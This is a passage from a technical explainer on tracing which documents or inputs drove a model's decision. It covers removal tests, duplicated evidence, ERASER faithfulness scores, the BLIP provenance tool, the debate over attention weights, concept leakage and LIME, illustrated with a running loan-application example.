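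Removing documents in groups solves this problem, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A file of ten documents allows 10 single removals, 45 removals of a pair, and 1,024 versions of the file in all. With twenty documents, there are more than a million versions. Shapley values, which divide the credit among the documents, average over all these versions, so the number of tests grows just as quickly.

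### Evidence that appears twice

In the application, two different documents prove income. In long reports, a single fact often appears in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey in which 92% of one group of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and in another chart and sentence on page 34. If a tester covers the first chart, a model can still find the answer in the other three places.

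Such copies are common. Yuan and colleagues took 154 questions about long documents, each with an official location for the answer, and found a copy elsewhere for 19.5% of them. Human reviewers then found copies that the first search had missed, which suggests the true share is nearly a third. Across that set and an earlier sample, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had such a copy.

Four models then received six pages that included both the official location and a copy, with parts of the text covered. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers remained correct.

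| Model | Official location covered | All known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering one location made no difference but covering them all did. A tester who stopped after covering one would have concluded that the model didn't need the passage. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions, so the differences between models mean little, but the gap between the columns is large for every model. GPT-6.1 Sol's 53% is partly due to an error in the test, because some values were still visible in a figure or a logo.

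The remedy is to remove all the copies together. This requires knowing which passages repeat one another, which is also necessary for adding up evidence correctly. Yuan and colleagues also had a model search for the copies. It found only about half of the pages that contained one, but covering the copies it found had 78% of the effect of covering every known copy.

Removing all copies of a fact together shows that the answer depended on the fact, but not which copy the model read. If the fact appears on pages 7 and 34, a model that read page 7 and a model that read page 34 would both answer correctly with either page available and fail with both removed. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removed passages can distinguish these two cases.

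### What to put in the gap

A file with a missing document may be unlike anything the system normally handles. Suppose a lender's software refuses every incomplete application. Removing the bank statement would then lead to a refusal whatever the applicant's savings were. To test whether her savings mattered, one would have to substitute a statement showing an empty account.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, compared these two kinds of test. They invented 100 clients, described each in 18 fields such as age and income, and asked language models to pick one of 13 financial advisers for each client. With two Claude models, putting a very different value in the field the model had ranked first changed the choice in about 62% of runs, and writing "unknown" there changed it in 53%. A similar value had less effect than a very different one. How much a source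 matters therefore depends on what it is compared with. For example, a decision may change if an applicant has no salary but stay the same if the salary is slightly lower.

Language models add another difficulty, because they may be able to answer without the documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 84% of questions correctly with no documents, about six percentage points more than with the documents a search had retrieved. When it received three true but irrelevant passages instead, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. A tester who deleted the documents would conclude that the model hardly needed them, while one who replaced them with irrelevant pages would conclude that it depended on them completely. Part of the difference arises because the researchers told the model to answer only from the documents, but had to drop that instruction when there were none.

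Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, change a fact instead of removing it, which avoids leaving a gap. They replace a date wherever it appears in the passages and ask the model the question again. If the model gives the new date, it used the passages, but if it gives the old one, it answered from memory.

They used these results to check the removal test, measuring how much less probable each answer became when they removed a passage. The drop should be larger for answers that came from the passages than for answers that came from memory. When they compared one answer of each kind, the answer from the passages had the larger drop only 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

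Editing has its own weaknesses. Qwen2.5-7B kept the old date in 5% of the cases with a clear result when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and in 16% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. An absurd date seems to make the model more likely to answer from memory, so the test partly creates the behaviour it measures. In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave both dates and added that the source looked wrong.

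Duplicated evidence also affected their first attempt. They had changed the dates in the passages but not in the titles, so a model could still read the true date. The unchanged titles roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

### Chance changes and hidden ones

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the same pages again, 3% of its answers to one set of questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. At that rate, if a tester removes each of ten irrelevant documents from a file once, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

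Repeated runs help if the tester also reruns the unchanged file to see how much the decision varies by chance. Pawar and colleagues ran each changed input three times and defined the necessity score as the share of those runs in which the decision differed from the original. Chance variation therefore raises the score of every field, including those with no influence.

The tester must also say what counts as a different answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a small model ten documents and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. They removed one document at a time and scored the change in the answer's words and citations from 0 to 1. The average was 0.97, so almost every word changed whichever document they removed. But the score counts a reworded "yes" as a new answer, so it doesn't show whether any document affected the verdict. They also set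 the cut-off for influence at the median score or higher, so unless all the scores are very low, at least half of the documents will count as influential, however little they matter.

A source can have a large effect on a model even when removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Faizan and Alharthi give the example of a model that assigns its preferred word a probability of 0.9 with a document and 0.6 without it. The model prints the same word both times, but removing the document lowers the word's log-odds from 2.20 to 0.41. That drop of 1.79 is more than one assertion contributed in Wu's example of combining sources.

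A document can change a decision while barely changing the probability of approval. If that probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the decision changes, although the log-odds have moved by only 0.08. A changed decision is therefore a poor measure of a document's strength, since it also depends on how close the case was to the cut-off. But the applicant may only want to know whether the document made the difference between approval and refusal, and a changed decision does show that.

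### Scores for explanations

Researchers turned the two tests into standard scores for explanations in 2019. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the words that justified each answer. They wanted to measure separately whether the words an explanation picks out had influenced the model. For an input x, let r be the part that the explanation names and m(x) the probability that the model gives to its original decision. The scores are

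comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model's confidence drops when the named evidence is removed. The sufficiency score should be low, despite its name, because the model should be nearly as confident when given only that evidence.

The three-document rule is either certain to approve or certain to refuse, so every probability is 1 or 0:

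| Documents named in the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| P and B | 1 | 0 |
| L and B | 1 | 0 |
| P, L and B | 1 | 0 |

Three different explanations get perfect scores, including one that lists the whole file. To keep explanations from scoring well just because they are long, DeYoung and colleagues compared them at fixed lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. This excludes the explanation that lists the whole file, but a tester still can't choose between the payslip and the letter.

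On real models, the scores separate good explanations from arbitrary ones. In film reviews, the words chosen by LIME, a method that explains a model after the fact, scored 0.19 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, while randomly chosen words scored 0.06 and 0.33. Some results look odd. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's sufficiency score was −0.15, so the model was more confident with fragments of the text than with all of it. LIME may have removed distractions, or the model may behave erratically on fragments unlike anything in its training. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best measures.

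Researchers still use both ideas. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the two names but counts how often the prediction changes, averaged over explanations of every length. Pawar and colleagues also count changed decisions, which works even if a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes measures for chains of written reasoning, based on how the distribution of possible answers shifts. One of its necessity measures ranked two models in the opposite order from what the researchers had predicted.

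The best explanation by one score is often not the best by another. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the explanation that needs the fewest deletions to reverse a decision can have the worst sufficiency score. Pawar and colleagues took the fields that models had named and ranked them once by necessity and once by sufficiency. In the adviser task, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. A weak correlation is to be expected because the two tests measure different things, so a single "faithfulness score" is hard to interpret unless one knows which test produced it.

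### A passage that reproduces the answer

Journalists in California are building a database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. They ask a language model for the names of the officers involved, and someone must then check the answer in a file that may have 35 pages. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a tool for this task that uses the sufficiency test to find a short passage to check.

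A selection of sentences from the text is called a *verifiable provenance* if the same model, asked the same question about those sentences alone, gives an equivalent answer. The selection is *minimal* if dropping any one sentence changes the answer. When the wording differs, a language model judges whether two answers are equivalent. Such judgments were correct for about 94% of 2,000 test pairs.

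A text of n sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections of sentences, too many to try them all. One could instead delete sentences one at a time, restoring any whose removal changes the answer. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words), this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question.

To roughly narrow down the text, BLIP first divides it into 20 blocks, ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and the answer, and adds them in that order until the model gives the original answer again. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points in the ranking.

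In the second phase, BLIP trims the remaining text by deleting one sentence, then two, then four, going back to one whenever the answer changes. It stops when deleting any single remaining sentence would change the answer. It works from the end backwards so that successive prompts begin with the same words, which the model's provider can process more cheaply.

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP with GPT-4o mini on 500 questions from each of five text datasets:

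| Dataset | Kind of text | Length of passage, as a share of the text | Cost, relative to the original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | scientific papers | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| NL_DEV | Wikipedia | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| CUAD | contracts | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| PubMedQA | medical texts | 11.3% | 1.2 |

The other two datasets consist of questions about large tables of films and restaurants, and the rows that justify each answer are known. BLIP's selection always included those rows, and for 96% to 100% of the questions it included nothing else.

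In all seven datasets, every passage BLIP returned reproduced the model's answer, but this was guaranteed because BLIP only returns passages that pass that test. Lin and colleagues' comparison with other methods is more informative. They showed three models a text, a question and its answer, and asked which sentences had contributed. On average over the five text datasets, the chosen sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All three models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do.

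A minimal passage isn't always the shortest one that reproduces the answer. Lin and colleagues describe a text of four sentences in which only sentence 1, sentences 1 to 3, and the whole text reproduce the answer. Dropping any one sentence from the group of three changes the answer, so one-at-a-time deletion stops there and never reaches sentence 1. They argue that this can't happen if every reproducing passage can grow back to the full text one sentence at a time without losing the answer. That condition is too weak. If sentences 1 and 4, and sentences 1, 2 and 4, also reproduce the answer, the condition holds, but deletion can still stop at the group of three. The near-perfect results on the tables suggest that such cases are rare in practice.

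### What does a reproduced answer prove?

A passage can reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a paper was published. A search might return an entry from the paper's reference list because the cited work appeared in the same year. Similarly, if the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone reproduces the answer, although the average depends on all five numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the method for questions that extract or combine facts, but not for averages or claims that something is absent.

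A passage can also pass the test by luck on yes-or-no questions, which make up 71% of the contract dataset. If the passage doesn't settle the question, the model still has to say yes or no, and it may well happen to repeat its earlier answer. A search makes this more likely because it tries many passages and keeps the ones that pass.

The model may also be able to answer from memory. It would then give the same answer with an empty passage, which the definition would count as the answer's provenance. Lin and colleagues report no test with an empty passage. In the table datasets, models can't have relied much on memory, since BLIP could then have deleted the relevant rows. The two Wikipedia datasets, where models are most likely to be able to answer from memory, have no such check.

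Even a passage that supports the answer may not be the one that the model used. The three-document rule shows this if the program, as in the earlier example, reads the letter only when there is no payslip. Suppose that the file lists the letter first, then the payslip, then the bank statement, and that a search tries deletions from the end:

1. Without the bank statement the program refuses, so the search keeps it.
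2. Without the payslip the program turns to the letter and approves, so the search drops the payslip.
3. Without the letter as well, the program refuses, so the search keeps it.

The search returns the letter and the bank statement. Together they reproduce the approval, and neither can be removed without losing it. But the program never opened the letter when it made the original decision. If the file had listed the payslip first, the search would have returned the payslip and the bank statement.

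BLIP can also look for several passages. Finding up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of answering the original question, and the search may still miss some. This hardly matters to the journalists, who want to check the officer's name and can do so with any passage that supports it. Eight people who tried BLIP rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity to the question and answer, though these ratings don't measure how faithful the passages are.

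Someone who wants to know about influence should also test necessity by removing the passage from the full text and asking the model again. If the answer changes, it depended on something in that passage. If it doesn't, the remaining text contains other evidence or the model can produce the answer without the text. But {L, B} passes this test too, because the payslip alone is not enough for approval.

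When two documents contain the same fact, a tester can sometimes find out which one a system read by changing the fact in one of them. Suppose the payslip and the letter both show a monthly income of €2,000, and the tester changes the letter to say €2,100. If the system prints the income it found, the figure shows which document it came from. This works only if the output includes such a detail, so it cannot be used when the output is just an approval. The conflict may also change how the system behaves, as it did when Qwen2.5-14B detected the altered dates and gave both versions.

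## When do weights inside a model misreport what drove a decision?

Removal tests require running the system repeatedly. A neural network already computes thousands of weights while making a decision, and reading them takes almost no extra computation. The best known are attention weights, which set how much the model takes from each part of its input. They are built-in weights, like the points in a lender's table.

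Suppose a model has turned each source into a value h. It gives each value a weight α between 0 and 1, makes the weights add up to 1, and computes

total = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

In a real network each h is a list of hundreds of numbers, and later steps turn the total into a decision. Single numbers are enough to show the problem:

| Source | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
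| Payslip | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bank statement | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

The payslip gets nine times as much attention as the bank statement, but the bank statement contributes more than five times as much to the total of 0.59. An applicant who saw only the attention weights would wrongly conclude that the payslip mattered more.

A removal test gives yet another answer. Deleting the payslip shifts all the attention to the bank statement and raises the total to 5, while deleting the bank statement lowers the total to 0.1. Removing the payslip therefore changes the total more, even though the payslip contributed little to it, because it was drawing attention away from the bank statement.

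### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show what drove a prediction. They trained networks on twelve tasks, such as judging film reviews and spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. Most of their results concern recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and mix information about the surrounding words into each word's value. They argued that if attention were a faithful explanation, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

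The first test compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention and one by the effect of removing each word. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average for film reviews was about 0.3, so, ties aside, the two rankings put about 65% of word pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. Across all tasks, the averages ran from 0.05 to 0.44. Attention agreed much better with another measure of importance in a simple network that doesn't mix information between words, which suggests that mixing causes part of the disagreement. In a network that does mix it, the weight on the word "waste" applies to a value that also contains information about neighbouring words.

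In their second test, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. One network had rated a film review as almost certainly negative, with a score of 0.01 and most of its attention on "waste". Different weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same score, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. On most tasks, the researchers could often find weights almost as different from the originals as possible that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. Patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in their records reveal the diagnosis.

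According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that removing words with high attention often had little effect on the prediction, while removing words with low attention sometimes ruined it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first of Jain and Wallace's tests and disputed the second. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce the misleading weights itself. It is also unsurprising that many weightings give the same result when a classifier reduces a 179-word review to one number, and finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

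Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention weights. When they forced all the weights to be equal, F1 scores on two news tasks fell by less than 0.01. Shuffling the weights can't do much harm on those tasks, so they left both out. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained the kind of network the argument had lacked, an *adversary* rewarded for making the same predictions as the original network while attending to different words. On film reviews, the adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Their attention weights differed by an average of 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.693.

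Finally, they took the weights from both networks and gave them to a much simpler one, which looks at each word in isolation and has to use the weights it receives. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
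| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped on every task, so they are not arbitrary. On both film tasks, the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights.

This shows that ordinary training tends to put attention on informative words, but not that the network's decision about a particular review depended on those words. The adversary made equally good decisions while attending to words that helped the simple network much less. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating attention as the only faithful account of a decision. For tracing, the most important result is the weak agreement between attention and removal, which nobody disputed.

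The adversary also shows how a company could mislead an auditor. The invented hiring system could keep favouring golfers while putting most of its attention weight on the language certificate, without making worse decisions.

### Attention in language models

Language models apply attention many times. They have dozens of layers, and each layer has several *heads*, each with its own set of weights. After a few layers, the value at any position already contains information from earlier positions.

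In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed how much attention four small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which may help a model keep track of context. They added a constant to the scores for these words and marks before the model turned its scores into attention weights. At the highest setting, this raised the attention on them by 16% to 24% in the models they checked.

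The extra attention did not significantly help GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and it seemed to harm the larger one. In OPT-1.3B it helped slightly over short distances and hurt slightly over longer ones. But prepositions do affect OPT-1.3B's predictions. Replacing those in the preceding 60 tokens lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.095, compared with 0.068 for replacing the same number of content words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words help through the information stored in their values, not through the amount of attention they receive.

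Their experiment supports this only weakly. They confirmed the increase in attention at a distance of five tokens, but the lack of benefit matters most at 40 to 90 tokens. The LLaMA results come from two runs per model. If a model already gave prepositions about the right amount of attention, adding more would not help, even if the original weights perfectly reflected influence.

The paper's figures suggest that how fast a model's attention fades with distance can help predict its ability to retrieve a fact, although the paper argues that it can't. At 80 tokens, attention had faded by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in the smaller LLaMA and 82% in OPT-1.3B, compared with its level at five tokens. The models ranked the right name above all the wrong ones in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials, respectively. The less a model's attention faded, the better it did, but three models of different sizes can't settle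 the question.

### Adding up attention for each source

For tracing, it is more useful to know whether attention predicts the result of a removal test. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, studied this in models that accept text, images, audio and video. Their sources are passages, images and stretches of about one second of sound or video. While the model writes a sentence, each source S gets the score

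s(S) = Σₜ Σᵢ aₜ(i)

Here aₜ(i) is the attention on input position i when the model writes token t of the sentence, averaged over all heads in the last third of the layers. The score is the sum of aₜ(i) over every position in the source and every token in the sentence.

Adding up the attention across a source's positions is important because evidence can be spread thinly. One second of video fills hundreds of positions, none of which gets much attention. When Yan and colleagues instead credited each token to the single position with the most attention, the credit went to the text of the question about 98% of the time.

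One test of attention scores replaced the highest-scoring sources with black frames, silence or blank text, and measured how much less probable the model's own answer became, compared with hiding the same number of random sources. The test was repeated with a ranking based on removing each source in turn, which took 16 to 41 extra runs per question. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the attention scores achieved 96% of that ranking's effect for video, 77% for audio and 95% for documents, with no extra runs.

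On documents, the same method achieved only about a quarter of the effect with another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5. Yan and colleagues then gave every head its own weight and fitted these weights to the results of 32 random removals for each training question. This raised the figure to 96%, so the heads did contain the necessary information, but removal tests were needed to interpret it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, about half of the fitted weights were negative, which means that attention from those heads counted against a source.

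Long sources also get more attention because they have more positions. For documents, size had a correlation of 0.51 with the plain scores but only 0.09 with the measured effects of removing them. A twelve-page bank statement could outrank a one-line letter just because it is longer. Dividing the scores by length overcorrected, but the fitted weights removed most of the bias.

These results are averages over hundreds of questions. With Qwen2.5-Omni, the correlation between the fitted scores and the measured effects of new removals was 0.85 for documents but only 0.33 for video. Attention is therefore a low-compute way to choose which documents to test first, but someone who disputes a decision should still ask for the test.

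### Concepts that carry more than their names

Designers can also attach weights to named concepts instead of words. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates whether each concept on a list applies to the case, then calculates its decision from those estimates. AnalyticScore, which scores exam answers from a checklist of statements, has the same structure. The weights in the second step are easy to read, but they mislead if an estimate contains information beyond the concept it is named for.

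In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with two concepts and a rule that gives "yes" if at least one of them applies. In one version of the model, the first step learned the concepts separately and passed on only a 0 or a 1. In two others, both steps trained together and the first could pass on any number in between. When training put little emphasis on getting the concepts right, the number for concept 1 followed the final answer more closely than it followed concept 1, an effect researchers call *leakage*.

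Invented numbers show how it works:

| Concept 1 applies | Concept 2 applies | Correct answer | Estimate for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the estimate is right about concept 1 every time. But the second step can ignore concept 2 and answer "yes" whenever the estimate for concept 1 is above 0.25. In the second row, the "yes" would then appear to result from concept 1, which is absent. The real reason is concept 2, which is encoded in the difference between 0.1 and 0.4. An inspector who corrected the 0.4 to 0 would change a right answer into a wrong one.

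Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H is the uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information I is the amount by which knowing something else reduces it. For each concept,

leakage = I(estimate; answer) / H(answer) − I(concept; answer) / H(answer)

with negative results counted as zero. If the two concepts are independent and each applies half the time, knowing whether concept 1 applies removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. The estimate in the table removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second score measures how much the estimates reveal about one another, beyond what the true concepts do.

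Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the final answers essentially perfectly. When they replaced the models' concept estimates with the true concepts, one model matched the accuracy that a second step trained on true concepts can reach. The other fell 67 percentage points short of it.

In one medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the model's concepts, so the model may learn to include signs of it in its estimate of the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

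### A defence of leakage

Passing on only a 0 or a 1 prevents most leakage, but it can make a model much less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. He trained models to identify 200 bird species from only 22 concepts. A model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A *hybrid* model, which could also use 500 unnamed values, was right 73.3% of the time and estimated the 22 concepts almost as well.

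He calls leakage *benign* if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage this, he trained the hybrid model to give good answers when it received the true concepts. He then compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid with those in the model without leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, while a hybrid without this training shared only 2.01.

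This is a good argument for using such models. A partial explanation of an accurate decision may well be more useful than a complete explanation of a poor one. The hybrid also leaves much of its extra information unnamed, which is less misleading than hiding it under "tumour grade". But comparing the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of hundreds of small ones. The unnamed values must account for most of the 26-percentage-point gain, so a list of the top concepts would omit something that decided many cases.

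Espinosa Zarlenga has since helped to show that the two conditions are not enough. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that even if a model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first, correcting a concept can do any amount of harm. This can happen because the unnamed values stay fixed during a correction, and the model may have learned to combine them with the original, incorrect estimate of the concept.

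They also trained bird models with 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the training method Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed, correcting all 50 improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for corrections that make predictions worse reduced this to 51.4%. Most of the harm was small, and accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. But an inspector who only has time to correct three of the 50 concepts can't be sure of improving the decision.

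### When two documents show the same income

Weights can describe a model's calculation correctly and still not say which document mattered. Suppose a lender's model learns its weights from past files, in which the payslip and the employer's letter both state the applicant's income. The part of the score that depends on income is

w_P × (income on payslip) + w_L × (income in letter)

If the two documents agreed in every past file, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Four models could fit equally well, with income in thousands of euros:

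| Model | Payslip weight | Letter weight | Score if both show 2 | Score if payslip shows 2 and letter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | −3 | 4 | 7 |

All four models give every past applicant the same score. The weights make the letter irrelevant in model A, and make a higher income in the letter count against the applicant in model D. Each set of weights accurately describes its own model. Some training methods favour one solution. Ridge regression, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for model C and 4 for A and B, so it would choose C. That preference comes from the method and is not evidence about the documents.

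The payslip and the letter will sometimes conflict, and the few files where they do determine how the model divides the weight between them. A typing error in one of those files could move most of the weight from the payslip to the letter.

Attention has the same weakness. If the payslip and the letter have the same value h, then

α_P h + α_L h = (α_P + α_L) h

and the model can shift attention from one to the other without changing anything. This may explain some of what Jain and Wallace found, since a network that mixes neighbouring words can give them similar values. Overlapping concepts may also be one reason why Espinosa Zarlenga's two models without leakage didn't share all five of their largest weights. A bird with black wings has dark wings too, and a model can put the weight on either.

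The lender can avoid the problem by reporting one combined weight for the two income documents. That combined weight is 2 in all four models. To do this, the lender again needs to know which documents repeat the same information.

### Conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanations fail because nobody trained the model to make them valid. They work at the company Guide Labs and have built a language model, Steerling-8B, whose explanations are part of its design. They set five conditions for such a model, and several methods described above fail at least one:

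| Condition | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model computes its output from the quantities that the explanation names | OmniTrace's fitted scores, which the model itself never uses |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Attention weights that don't match the results of removal |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for changes of this kind | Attention weights that someone has shuffled by hand |
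| Interpretation | The name of each quantity describes what it contains | A "tumour grade" that also contains signs of spread |
| Coverage | The named quantities account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | A list of bird concepts that omits 500 unnamed values |

The first three conditions make up *causal faithfulness*, which concerns the quantities inside the model and their effects. The last two make up *semantic faithfulness*, which concerns the descriptions that people read. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. The explanation may be causally faithful because it predicts exactly what happens when someone weakens this concept, but a reader who sees only the word "sports" would misunderstand the decision.

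Steerling-8B calculates a score for each word y that it could write, by adding up contributions from named concepts:

score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₖ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the part of the score the concepts don't explain. The contributions are exact because the model actually calculates the score this way. The concept names come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which Madsen and colleagues used to label over a trillion tokens of training text. Extra penalties in training discourage hidden information in the concepts and too much reliance on ρ.

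The training also prepares the model for removal tests. During training, the model repeatedly restores words hidden behind a special mask, so when a tester later masks part of an application, the input resembles what the model has already seen.

Madsen and colleagues trained models across a thousandfold range of computing power, with and without the named concepts. Including the concepts slightly reduced performance, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of their output. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark results of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is good evidence that a language model can be interpretable without being weak.

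Weights can mislead when two concepts carry the same evidence. Madsen and colleagues recognise that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations, and they use the same library of concepts in every training run so that at least the names stay fixed. But the weight could still fall on "employment" in one run and "salaries" in another.

Tracing concepts back to documents raises the same difficulty. Steerling-8B's contributions are exact for the concepts, but an opaque network computes how strongly each concept applies to the input. To find which part of the input mattered, Madsen and colleagues mask one token at a time. If a lender did this with whole documents under the rule "(P or L) and B", the payslip and the letter would each score zero, as in the earlier removal tests. Adding the two scores wrongly predicts that masking both would also change nothing. The explanation therefore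 meets the agreement condition when a tester masks either income document alone, but fails it when the tester masks both.

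## How well do explanations computed afterwards trace a decision?

LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc explanation methods, run the system on altered inputs, as a removal test does. But they remove documents in many combinations and reduce the results to one number per document.

Post-hoc values such as SHAP values look like built-in weights, but they summarise many hypothetical runs and have no effect on the decision. In the lender's points table, the payslip (P) and the letter (L) are worth 1 point each, the bank statement (B) is worth 2, and approval requires 3. If the lender cuts the payslip to 0 points, it will refuse everyone who sends only a payslip and a bank statement, whereas changing the payslip's SHAP value to 0 leaves every applicant's decision the same.

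### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It has four steps:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or documents. A version of the case is then a list z₁, …, zₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if the version keeps part i and 0 if it doesn't.
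2. Create many versions by dropping parts at random, and run the model f on each.
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original case, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Find the sum g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ that makes the total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, usually with a limit on how many parts may have a weight.

The weights w₁ to wₙ are the explanation. For the rule "(P or L) and B" there are only eight versions of the file, so one can try them all. If D² is the number of missing documents, the weights depend on σ as follows:

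| | Payslip | Letter | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ very large (all versions count equally) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| σ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| σ close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row matches the result of removing one document at a time. All three rows explain the same decision under the same rule, and the person running LIME chooses σ.

The simple model can also fit badly. If all versions count equally, it predicts 0.5 for a file that contains only the bank statement, although the rule refuses that file. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is far from linear even near the case, and they suggest measuring and reporting the fit. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, adds that running the method twice on the same case can produce different explanations because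 the sampling is random.

### SHAP

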